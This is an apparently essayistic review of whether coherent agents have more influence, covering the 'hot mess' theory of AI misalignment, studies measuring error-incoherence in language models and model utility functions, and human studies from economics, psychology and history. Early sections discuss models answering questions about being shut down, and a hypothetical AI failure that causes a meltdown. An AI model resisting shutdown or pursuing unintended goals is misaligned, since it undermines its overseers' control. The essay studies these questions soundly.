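It is easier to measure how consistently an AI system works towards a goal than how consistently a person does, because researchers can give the system the same task many times and compare what it does. Much of this work goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that humans, seemingly the cleverest creatures on Earth, constantly sabotage themselves. He was questioning a common fear that a very intelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue a slightly wrong goal, with disastrous results. This fear assumes that greater intelligence brings greater coherence.

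He tested the idea by asking 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning for their judgments. Some of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this was true among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike.

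Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several reasons for caution. His subjects disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence. They may have mistaken complexity for incoherence. He suggested that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

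The question he put to the second group causes a further problem, because it asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of later work, argued that these are different properties. A thermostat fits a simple utility function better than Google does, because it does one thing and Google does thousands, but that doesn't mean Google's projects undo one another. The commenter's example of self-undermining is a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without changing their approach. Of the two kinds of incoherence, only self-undermining resembles the steps backwards in the model.

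An agent can reduce the loss from efforts that oppose each other without eliminating the loss from dividing its effort among several goals. In the discussion of DragonGod's essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, one reply suggested that, through learning, an agent's various motives may stop interfering with one another even if the agent as a whole never adopts a single utility function. Paul could keep supporting both malaria prevention and the theatre, and would only need to stop paying for the campaign against nets.

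Sohl-Dickstein also noted that more intelligent agents might be less coherent and still achieve more. He described an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. In the step model, greater capability means longer steps. An agent with p = 0.55 and steps of 20 units can expect to advance 20,000 units in 10,000 steps, twice as far as a perfectly consistent agent with steps of one unit. For the same reason, a capable agent may have little motive to become more coherent. The commenter who distinguished the two properties added that such an agent might get more of what it wants by acting on its inconsistent motives than by spending effort on making them consistent.

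### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the conjecture on AI systems directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models, the programs behind chatbots, the same questions at least 30 times each and looked at how their mistakes varied. If the right answer is C and a model always answers B, its error is all bias. If it answers A, B and D about equally often, much of its error is variance. The two add up according to a standard formula:

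Error = bias² + variance

The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. A value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

One task was to fix bugs in real software, and automatic checks tested each fix. Suppose a model's code passes one check in 27 of 30 runs. Its average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of a perfect 1, so bias² is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The total error is therefore 0.1, and error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1, or 0.9.

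The other tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, and questions about how an AI system would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being shut down. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3. Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, so they didn't test the stronger models that have appeared since.

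Their most robust finding was that, across the tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the 30 attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

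The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

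This last experiment is the closest to the step model, and it suggests that averaging several attempts can limit cancellation. Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. A person who sleeps on a decision for several nights may benefit in the same way. But some actions can't be averaged, such as Paul's signing of his will, and Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't return to the starting point and try again.

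They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, because it depends on how random an agent's errors are and not on how many it makes. By this measure, a model that rarely fails but fails randomly is far less coherent than a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything, which counts as perfectly coherent.

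Arithmetic bears him out. For a single check that a model passes with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is simply p. Applied to the step model, the measure gives the agent with p = 0.9 a score of 0.9 and the agent with p = 0.5 a score of 0.5. The agent that covers 8,000 units comes out as more incoherent than the one that gets nowhere. High error-incoherence is therefore compatible with a great deal of influence. (With many checks of differing difficulty the relation is looser, and the finding about length doesn't follow from it, since models were generally less accurate on the questions that took them longer.)

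A co-author of the paper accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post but defended the research. He replied that developers are working hard to reduce the total number of errors, and that he was asking what the remaining errors will look like. Total error can fall while the random share of it rises, which also answers a commenter who found it absurd that AI agents could be getting less coherent while companies compete to have them finish longer and longer tasks.

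They also disagreed about whether errors become more coherent as models grow. RobertM pointed out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. However, those two are his 2023 survey and the experiment with very small models. The safest reading is his own, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

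Even the result about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that more answers to a question can seem plausible after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one. If so, long attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as a single problem, because the failures behind it have different causes and need different remedies.

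Some variation serves an agent's goal. A commenter on RobertM's critique observed that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. A good rock, paper, scissors player has to be unpredictable, so anyone who judged the player against the target move from a single round would record a lot of variance. The player's efforts don't cancel out, because the unpredictability keeps opponents from winning.

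An agent's influence also depends on how often it acts. Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's squared error is variance, so the variance is nine times bias², and that its errors push some quantity in the world up or down. Over N independent runs, the random part of the total grows with the square root of N, while the systematic part grows with N. The two are equal after nine runs, and after 900 the systematic part is ten times larger. A chatbot that answers millions of people could therefore have large effects in a consistent direction even if most of the error in any single answer were random. Sohl-Dickstein is right that inconsistent errors are less likely to add up to a plan, but the small bias still accumulates over many runs, as it does for the agent with p = 0.55.

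### Evidence of growing coherence

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more favourable view of how coherent AI systems are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, asked each model which it preferred, and looked for the utility function that best fitted its answers.

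The more capable the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options produced circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random between each pair. The models' preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility as capability increased.

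These results don't contradict the finding that errors become less consistent over long tasks, because choosing between two sentences takes a moment, while repairing software may take dozens of actions. Paul would probably say that malaria matters more than the theatre every time he was asked, so his stated preferences wouldn't be circular, but what he does is inconsistent from month to month.

The method also may make preferences look tidier than they are. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say they had no preference, as the owner of the Fabergé egg might. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This sensibly corrects for a habit of choosing whichever option comes first, but it makes a model with that habit look indifferent when its answers depend on something irrelevant.

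Mazeika and colleagues moved from preferences towards action by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. They compared the answers with the utilities they had already estimated. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from, and a model that names its second favourite isn't working against its own preferences. However, the models only had to state their choices, not act on them.

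They also altered a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, built from profiles drawn from United States census data. The change reduced the model's political biases and carried over to new scenarios. This is close to the first half of a swap test. To complete the test, someone would have to give the original and altered models the same long task and compare what each brought about.

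## Do consistent people get more done?

A full swap test is impossible on a person, because nobody can replace someone's values and leave everything else about them unchanged. To learn whether consistency helps people, researchers have to compare people who already differ in it. Economists have mostly looked at money, which affects influence because richer people have more to spend on whatever they value. Psychologists have studied whether people act on conflicting goals, and whether someone who never wavers can change what others do.

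### Contradictions in a shopping basket

Economists can look for inconsistent preferences by studying what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables in May, when meat costs $2 a kilo and vegetables cost $1. In June the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables. She spends $10 each month, though the basket she chose in the other month would have cost only $8. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

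If these prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it cost $8 and sell it to her when she would pay $10. He would make $4 for every $20 she spent, or 20 per cent. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this percentage the money pump index. They calculated it for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993.

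Of these households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The index was typically about 6 per cent, which comes to $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. This overstates the households' potential losses, because the index covers only the months that conflict with each other. Echenique and colleagues divided the two years into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 possible pairs, and a typical household had two conflicting pairs. A hypothetical trader who exploited both would have taken about $50 of the roughly $5,500 that the household spent on food.

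Some of the contradictions may not have been real, because the data contained shelf prices and shoppers with coupons paid less. Once Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors of that size, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient, so this doesn't prove that the households were consistent. Even if every contradiction was real, only about 1 per cent of a typical household's food budget was at risk, too little to reduce the household's influence much. Households may make costlier mistakes with mortgages and pensions, which the grocery data don't cover.

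### Consistency and wealth

Poorer households' choices contradicted each other somewhat more severely than richer households' did, which raises the possibility that inconsistency keeps people poor. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* with 1,182 adults from a nationally representative Dutch survey panel. Each participant played 25 rounds of a computer game, dividing points between two accounts in each round. They knew that the computer would pay out only one account and was equally likely to pick either. The rate for trading points between the accounts changed from round to round.

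The economists scored each participant from 0 to 1. The shopper with the two baskets would score 0.8, because her contradiction disappears if we count her as rejecting only baskets that cost less than 80 per cent of what she spent. The participants averaged 0.881. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, as did younger people and men.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, excluding pensions. In their main analysis of 517 households, a household had about 18 per cent more wealth if the person who managed its finances scored one standard deviation higher. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15 and 19 per cent. For a household with €93,000, about the median, 18 per cent is nearly €17,000. They compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, so the difference isn't just because consistent people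 earn more. Adjusting for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan made little difference to the result.

Choi and colleagues concluded that the game measures a general ability to make decisions, and that this ability influences wealth. That may be right, but a correlation can't establish it. Wealth might make people more consistent, since players divide money between two risky accounts, and people with savings get practice at doing this with investments. The researchers didn't follow anyone's consistency over time, so they couldn't tell whether it came before the wealth.

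Intelligence or schooling could also make people both wealthier and more consistent. Many of the participants had answered three short puzzles, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (The answer is 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first.) Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12 per cent more wealth, and taking the puzzles into account somewhat weakened the link between wealth and consistency. Results from a full intelligence test might have weakened it further, but the researchers had none. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that a programme that helped girls in Malawi stay at school made their later choices more consistent.

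To show that consistency itself makes people richer, researchers would have to make some people more consistent, change nothing else about them, and see whether they accumulated more wealth.

The score also measures something narrower than the holy madman's coherence. Paul, who forgets his donations, might still score very well. Participants can lose marks for reasons unrelated to divided values, such as misjudging a payoff or letting the mouse slip. And a participant who puts every point in the left-hand account in every round scores a perfect 1, even when the right-hand account offers more for the same points. Choi and colleagues devised a stricter score that penalises this, but it didn't help to predict wealth once they had taken the ordinary score into account.

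### Is anyone consistent in general?

If the game measures a general ability, people who are consistent in it should also be consistent elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They compared two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases with the same customer's choices in a 22-round version of the game. The average consistency score was about 0.94 in both settings, but the correlation between a customer's consistency in the game and in the shop was close to zero on all four measures the researchers used.

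Part of the explanation may be noise in the supermarket data, which would make a real connection between the two abilities hard to detect. Chen and colleagues used a test that tries to distinguish people who approximately maximise a utility function from people who choose at random. In the game, 77 per cent of the customers passed, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket. Discounts, seasons and the time of day all affected how consistent the shopping looked.

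But noise is probably not the whole explanation. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, about sharing money with a stranger, and about food. The correlations between their consistency scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order on every task. So even under controlled conditions, someone who is consistent about risk is only moderately likely to be consistent about food. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of separate skills, which would make it harder to classify people as simply coherent or incoherent, as we might after comparing Ruth and Paul.

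### The search for people who paid for incoherence

Psychologists have also looked for direct evidence that inconsistency harms people. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) searched the research literature and found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but none documented a person being repeatedly exploited in this way.

They found 1,036 articles on procedural invariance and preference reversals. In a typical reversal, someone would rather play a gamble with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 than one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, but asks a higher price for the second gamble. A trader can sell this person the second gamble at the high price, exchange it for the first, and buy the first back cheaply. Only four of the articles tested whether reversals cost people anything, and in those experiments people quickly learned to avoid them. In one,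 a third of choices were reversals at the start, but fewer than 5 per cent were after nine rounds with a trader who exploited them.

In 2011 one of the psychologists also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers on judgment and decision-making for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The replies mentioned ten studies, and only one that was new to the psychologists seemed to deserve a closer look. It showed people placing bets that broke the rules of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

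Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to need checking, or may have looked for it, found nothing and been unable to publish. The search was also best suited to finding losses that somebody else could exploit. It could easily miss waste like that of Robert, the hospital director, which a researcher would notice only by knowing what he wanted and what else he could have bought.

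Consistent beliefs don't seem to be especially accurate, either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The participants estimated how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, how often it correctly clears a healthy man, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have the disease. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be, so the researchers could check whether each person's beliefs were consistent, and then compare them with the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs had led to economic loss.

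Coherent but false beliefs can do enormous damage when a powerful person acts on them. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 per cent sure that it does, has coherent beliefs. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and delayed treatment, and by one estimate about 330,000 people died as a result. The policy had a large effect, but unless the government wanted those people to die, it failed by the government's own standards.

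### Goals that get in each other's way

We can learn little from these studies about people who are torn between their goals. Goals can compete for time or money, as malaria nets and the theatre do in Paul's case, or they can be incompatible in themselves. The psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King give the example of a person who tries both to keep relationships equal and to dominate people.

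In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), Emmons and King asked 88 undergraduates, in two studies, to list 15 things they were typically trying to do. The students rated how much these strivings conflicted with one another and how ambivalent they felt about each. They also kept diaries and recorded their thoughts and activities at intervals during the day. Students with more conflict reported worse moods and more physical complaints. They were also less likely to act on the conflicting strivings and spent more time thinking about them.

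This is closer to Demski's picture of a person at war with himself, and it gives some support to the idea that inner conflict leads to inaction. But 88 students are a small sample, and the causation may run the other way. A student who keeps failing to exercise may come to feel that exercise conflicts with everything else. The result also doesn't show that these students got less done overall, since someone who spends an evening worrying about one goal may still have acted on the other fourteen that day.

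### Persuasion by a steady minority

The evidence so far only weakly supports premise 1, the claim that incoherent agents have little influence. But this evidence concerns what people achieve with their own resources, and inconsistency may hinder them more when they need to persuade others. If Paul recommends mosquito nets to a friend in March and a campaign against nets in April, the friend has little reason to follow either recommendation.

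The best-known experiment on this is by Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969). They showed groups of six people 36 blue slides of varying brightness and asked each person to name the colour of every slide aloud. In some groups, two of the six were secretly working for the experimenters and called every slide green. The other four then said "green" in about 8 per cent of their answers, and roughly a third said it at least once. In other groups, the two accomplices said "green" for 24 of the slides and "blue" for 12, and the other four said "green" only about 1 per cent of the time, hardly more than people did in groups with no accomplices.

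The wavering pair said "green" two-thirds as often as the steady pair but had only about a seventh of the effect. In the step model, an agent that moves towards its goal two-thirds of the time gets a third as far as one that always does. So inconsistency reduced persuasion in this experiment more than it reduces progress in the model, presumably because each "blue" also gave listeners a reason to discount the next "green". This is the best experimental support for the holy madman. But even the steady pair left more than 90 per cent of the answers unchanged, and the participants had nothing at stake.

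Later research suggests that people can vary what they say and still be persuasive, provided that others can see a rule behind it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues varied the experiment in 1974 by having the accomplices call the slides "green" or "green-blue". When the answers followed the brightness of the slides, the accomplices were at least as persuasive as when they always said "green". When they mixed the same two answers at random, they had almost no influence. Wendy Wood and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in *Minority Influence* (1994) and found that minorities had more influence when others saw them as consistent. This influence tended to appear more in what people said privately or on related questions than in what they said in front of the group.

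When people have to act together, a small minority may accomplish nothing, however consistent it is. Damon Centola and colleagues studied this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), using ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, members met in pairs, saw a photograph of a face and proposed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced accomplices who always used a different one. The new name took over when the accomplices made up about a quarter of the group or more, but the old name survived when there were fewer.

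One committed person in a group of 24 is about 4 per cent of it, far below that threshold. The members who met him would lose a little money and go on using the name that worked with everyone else. Centola and colleagues expect the threshold to differ from a quarter in other settings. Where thresholds exist, influence doesn't grow in proportion to effort, because one more committed person may change nothing or may convert the whole group, depending on how many there are already.

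None of the accomplices in these experiments needed coherent preferences. They followed one instruction for less than an hour, and outside the laboratory they could have been as muddled as Paul. Their own values didn't affect the result either, because the experimenters chose their answers. The accomplices influenced people by behaving steadily on one question. Paul could do the same by speaking up for malaria nets every time the subject arose, even if his other opinions were inconsistent.

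### Benjamin Lay and the Quakers

Benjamin Lay (1682–1759) seems to be a real example of a holy madman who won. He was an English Quaker, about four feet tall, who had worked as a sailor and had seen slavery in Barbados. He settled in Pennsylvania in 1732, when many prominent Quakers there owned slaves. Marcus Rediker's biography *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017) recounts that Lay refused to use anything slaves had produced, made his own clothes and lived in a cave. In 1738 he went to the Quakers' yearly meeting with a hollowed-out book that held a bladder of red juice. He denounced slave-owning, ran a sword through the book and spattered the people near him with what looked like blood.

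The Quakers disowned Lay. Twenty years later, in 1758, the same yearly meeting agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and he lived just long enough to hear of it. In 1776 the meeting barred its members from owning slaves.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Lay. To apply the swap test, we would have to know what the Quakers would have done if he had cared about something else, and other people were also pressing them to change. John Woolman and Anthony Benezet campaigned for years by writing, visiting slave-owners and reasoning with them. Woolman was as strict with himself as Lay, but much gentler with others. The Seven Years' War also drove many Quakers out of Pennsylvania politics and strengthened those who wanted a stricter religious life. Lay may have made the quieter reformers look reasonable, or raised a question that Woolman later answered. He may also have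 hardened some slave-owners against the cause and delayed it.

Other Quakers had opposed slavery earlier without success. A small group in Germantown signed a protest in 1688, and the higher meetings set it aside. Ralph Sandiford published a book against slavery in 1729 and died four years later with nothing changed. Far fewer people have heard of Sandiford than of Lay, and nobody remembers most of the zealots whose causes failed. Suppose that 1,000 people devote their lives to unpopular causes, ten succeed, and historians write only about those ten. Every zealot their readers encounter will have succeeded, though the true rate is 1 per cent. To judge whether zeal helped, readers would also need to know how often half-hearted supporters of similar causes succeeded.

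Lay's own life allows a rough comparison, because he opposed both slavery and the killing of animals, and refused to eat meat. He was equally firm about both causes in front of the same Quakers, but they went on eating meat.

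## Can values shape the world without a coherent agent pursuing them?

When the Quakers barred their members from owning slaves, Benjamin Lay had been dead for 17 years. The rule bound people who had never met him, and probably few of them shared his zeal. So values can affect the world even when nobody like Lay is pursuing them. Weak preferences can add up across many people, and customs can outlast whoever started them. A capable person can act for someone less capable, and a way of living can itself be part of what makes the world better. But some processes also change the world a great deal without being guided by anyone's values.

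### Adding up weak preferences

Suppose the 10,000 residents of a town vote on whether to turn a disused railway yard into a park or a car park. They all want the park, but they are careless, and each has only a 55 per cent chance of voting for it. This is the step model again, with voters in place of steps. The park should win by about 1,000 votes, give or take about 100. If they had all wanted the car park, it should have won by the same margin. The residents' shared values therefore almost completely determine the result, even though no single voter is reliable. One resident's values matter very little, since reversing that resident's preference shifts the expected margin by only a fifth of a vote.

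This works because the residents' values agree and their mistakes are independent. If a badly designed ballot led most of them to tick the wrong box, a larger electorate would make the wrong result more certain.

Markets add up preferences too, with money in place of votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy. People can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, transport workers and baristas do their jobs, mostly for their own reasons, and nobody has to pursue the goal of supplying the whole country. But if people had preferred tea, farmers would have grown more tea and less coffee. Customers' purchases together determine what shops stock, even when their preferences conflict.

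### Why a market need not be an agent

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in a conversation with Nate Soares that the market is not itself a coherent agent. Soares later wrote up the conversation in stylised form. Wentworth accepted that it is usually hard to pump money out of a market, because traders compete to exploit any opening. But he held that a system can be safe from money pumps and still have no utility function.

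An example adapted from theirs shows the difficulty. A market consists of Alice, who mostly likes peppers, and Bob, who mostly likes mushrooms. Alice scores a bundle of p peppers and m mushrooms as p × p × m, and Bob scores it as p × m × m. At a price of one pepper per mushroom, they stop trading when Alice has twice as many peppers as mushrooms and Bob has twice as many mushrooms as peppers. An outsider offers them 30,000 peppers for 9,000 mushrooms.

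If Bob has 10,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Alice has almost nothing, Bob decides whether to trade. He accepts because the trade would raise his score from 4 trillion to 4.84 trillion. If Alice is the rich one, with 20,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms, she refuses because the trade would lower her score from 4 trillion to 2.5 trillion. The market price is the same in both cases, so an outsider who knew only the price couldn't predict whether the trade would be accepted.

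Soares replied that the market might still have consistent preferences about who gets what. Wentworth answered that the market would then pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose one trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and in another Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, though the two together would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off. Soares thought that clever traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. But he agreed that many real systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

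Wentworth later came to agree with much of this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author named David imagine choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, Wentworth vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. But they could agree in advance that each will sometimes give way, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before and with pepperoni in some of the cases where they used to have mushroom. Enough such contracts would turn the pair into a single utility maximiser, provided that they expect the same offers and their bargaining doesn't break down. A commenter objected that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which each party vetoes anything they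 like less than what the pair already have.

Economists use a related concept, the representative agent, whose preferences represent those of a whole population. Jackson and Yariv (2020), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that such an agent exists only under strong restrictions. Among other things, each person must value an extra unit of a good equally however much they already have. Many utility functions common in economics fail this requirement, including logarithmic ones like those in Soares's original example.

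A group can be inconsistent even when all its members are consistent. Suppose two sisters own a wood and can sell the timber for 8 next year or 10 the year after. One sister halves the value of anything for each year she has to wait, while the other doesn't mind waiting. They each score both options and choose the one with the higher total. Today, selling next year scores 4 + 8 = 12 and selling the year after scores 2.5 + 10 = 12.5, so they plan to wait. A year later, selling at once scores 8 + 8 = 16 and waiting scores 5 + 10 = 15, so they sell, even though neither sister has changed how she values waiting.

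Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when people differ in how they discount the future, a group can avoid such reversals only by letting one person dictate its choices or by passing up changes that would benefit some people and harm nobody. In their laboratory experiments, fewer than 2 per cent of the people who had to plan for a group did so consistently over time.

The members' values still have influence. If both sisters had been patient, they would have kept the timber for another year. Whether Alice and Bob take the outsider's offer depends on the tastes of whichever of them is rich. A market or a pair of sisters can pass the swap test without having a single ranking of outcomes, though in a market the rich have much more influence than the poor.

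### Customs that outlast their founders

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a stock of practices and beliefs that survive if people keep copying them. Some, such as recipes, currencies and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Competition between communities used to limit the damage from such customs, because communities that suffered badly from them tended to lose out to rivals, and the customs disappeared with them.

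A custom can have large effects even if its founder's values had little influence. If the first person to mint coins in some region had cared nothing for trade, somebody else would probably have minted them soon afterwards, because coins are useful. A founder's values matter more when several customs would have lasted equally well. Suppose Paul spends one evening persuading his choir to hold a Christmas collection for malaria nets. The choir may go on collecting for years after he has left and forgotten about it. If he had loved opera instead, the choir might be collecting for an opera house.

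How long his influence lasts depends on the choir. If the members have a 90 per cent chance each year of keeping the collection as it was, it has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving unchanged for 20 years. A treasurer who looks up what the choir did last time, even one who doesn't care about malaria, might raise the yearly chance to 99 per cent, which would raise the 20-year chance to 82 per cent.

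Nesov has argued that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, means the future will be less good by our values than it could have been. A reader replied that humanity's values are more like its musical tastes, a collage that new people keep adding to, and that he wanted them to change. They disagreed about whether to regret the loss of influence, but both expected values to drift unless somebody prevented it.

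### Wishes that someone else serves

A six-year-old girl who wants a bicycle has no money and may want a dog instead within days. But her parents can save, compare prices and remember her birthday, so she may well get the bicycle. If she had wanted a drum kit, they might have bought that. Her wishes have influence because people with money and foresight respond to them. A cat's preferences have influence in the same way if its owner tries two brands of food and buys the one it finishes.

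Acting in someone's interests doesn't always give their wishes influence. A father who feeds his son broccoli regardless of what the boy wants may be doing him good, but the boy's wishes have no effect on what he eats.

A helper who does want to follow someone's wishes has to work out what they are, which is difficult if the person behaves inconsistently. Suppose Paul asks Ruth to manage his giving. Over the last ten months he has made seven gifts to the malaria charity and three of the same size to the theatre. Ruth can explain this record in several ways:

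- Paul cares only about malaria, and gives to the theatre by mistake 30 per cent of the time. She should send everything to the malaria charity.
- He cares about both causes and is dividing his money exactly as he wants. She should keep to seven parts and three.
- He cares only about the theatre, but often gives to the malaria charity because Ruth might ask. She should send everything to the theatre.

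All three explanations fit the record equally well, and another ten months of gifts in the same proportions wouldn't help her choose between them. To infer someone's values from their behavior, a helper has to assume something about what kinds of mistakes they make. A coherent person is easier to help because there are fewer mistakes to account for.

Ruth can ask him, or remind him of the malaria charity and see whether he is grateful or annoyed. But he may tell her what he thinks she wants to hear, so she has to decide how far to trust his answers. If the evidence is inconclusive, she will be tempted to settle on the first explanation because she cares about malaria herself. Her values would then determine where the money goes, and Paul's would have lost their influence without either of them noticing.

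There may be no single right answer for her to find. A contributor to LessWrong argued this by comparing people with thermostats. A thermostat seems to want the whole house warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing to unblock them, and now behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Someone who knows how the thermostat works has nothing more to learn about which of these it "really" wanted. The writer thinks people are similar. A man who would have eaten fresh fruit in his ancestors' environment eats Doritos where shops sell them, and no single description of his desires is correct for every environment.

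A reader replied that people differ from thermostats because they can ask themselves what they want. That seems right, and it gives a helper better evidence than behavior alone. But a theory of someone's values then also has to explain how that person reflects on them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes up the same dispute among people who design AI systems. According to the paper, researchers typically describe a badly aligned system as one whose utility function differs from the one humans intended, even though critics have questioned for years whether preferences and utility functions can serve this purpose.

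### Living what one values

In Nesov's terms, Paul at the theatre is an incarnation of his values more than an instrument of them. His evening out passes the swap test in a small way, because if he had valued solitude, he would have been walking by the river instead of sitting in the audience. He doesn't need to plan far ahead, persuade anybody or have consistent preferences to make this difference.

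The difference is small for one person but can be large across a whole community. If everyone in a community values music, and most of them play or sing on some evenings, their world contains a great deal of music, even if they are all as disorganised as Paul.

However, a community's values can make a large difference to its members' lives and a much smaller one to the laws and economies around them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work and have strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures are marginal within the states that now surround them.

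### Effects that nobody's values steer

Natural selection has had larger effects on living things than any agent, though it has no values. It favours traits that lead to more descendants. Kulveit and colleagues note that animals often benefit from this, because pain helps them avoid injury and the pleasure of eating keeps them fed. But the benefit is incidental, and a mutation that made an animal happier but less fertile would tend to disappear.

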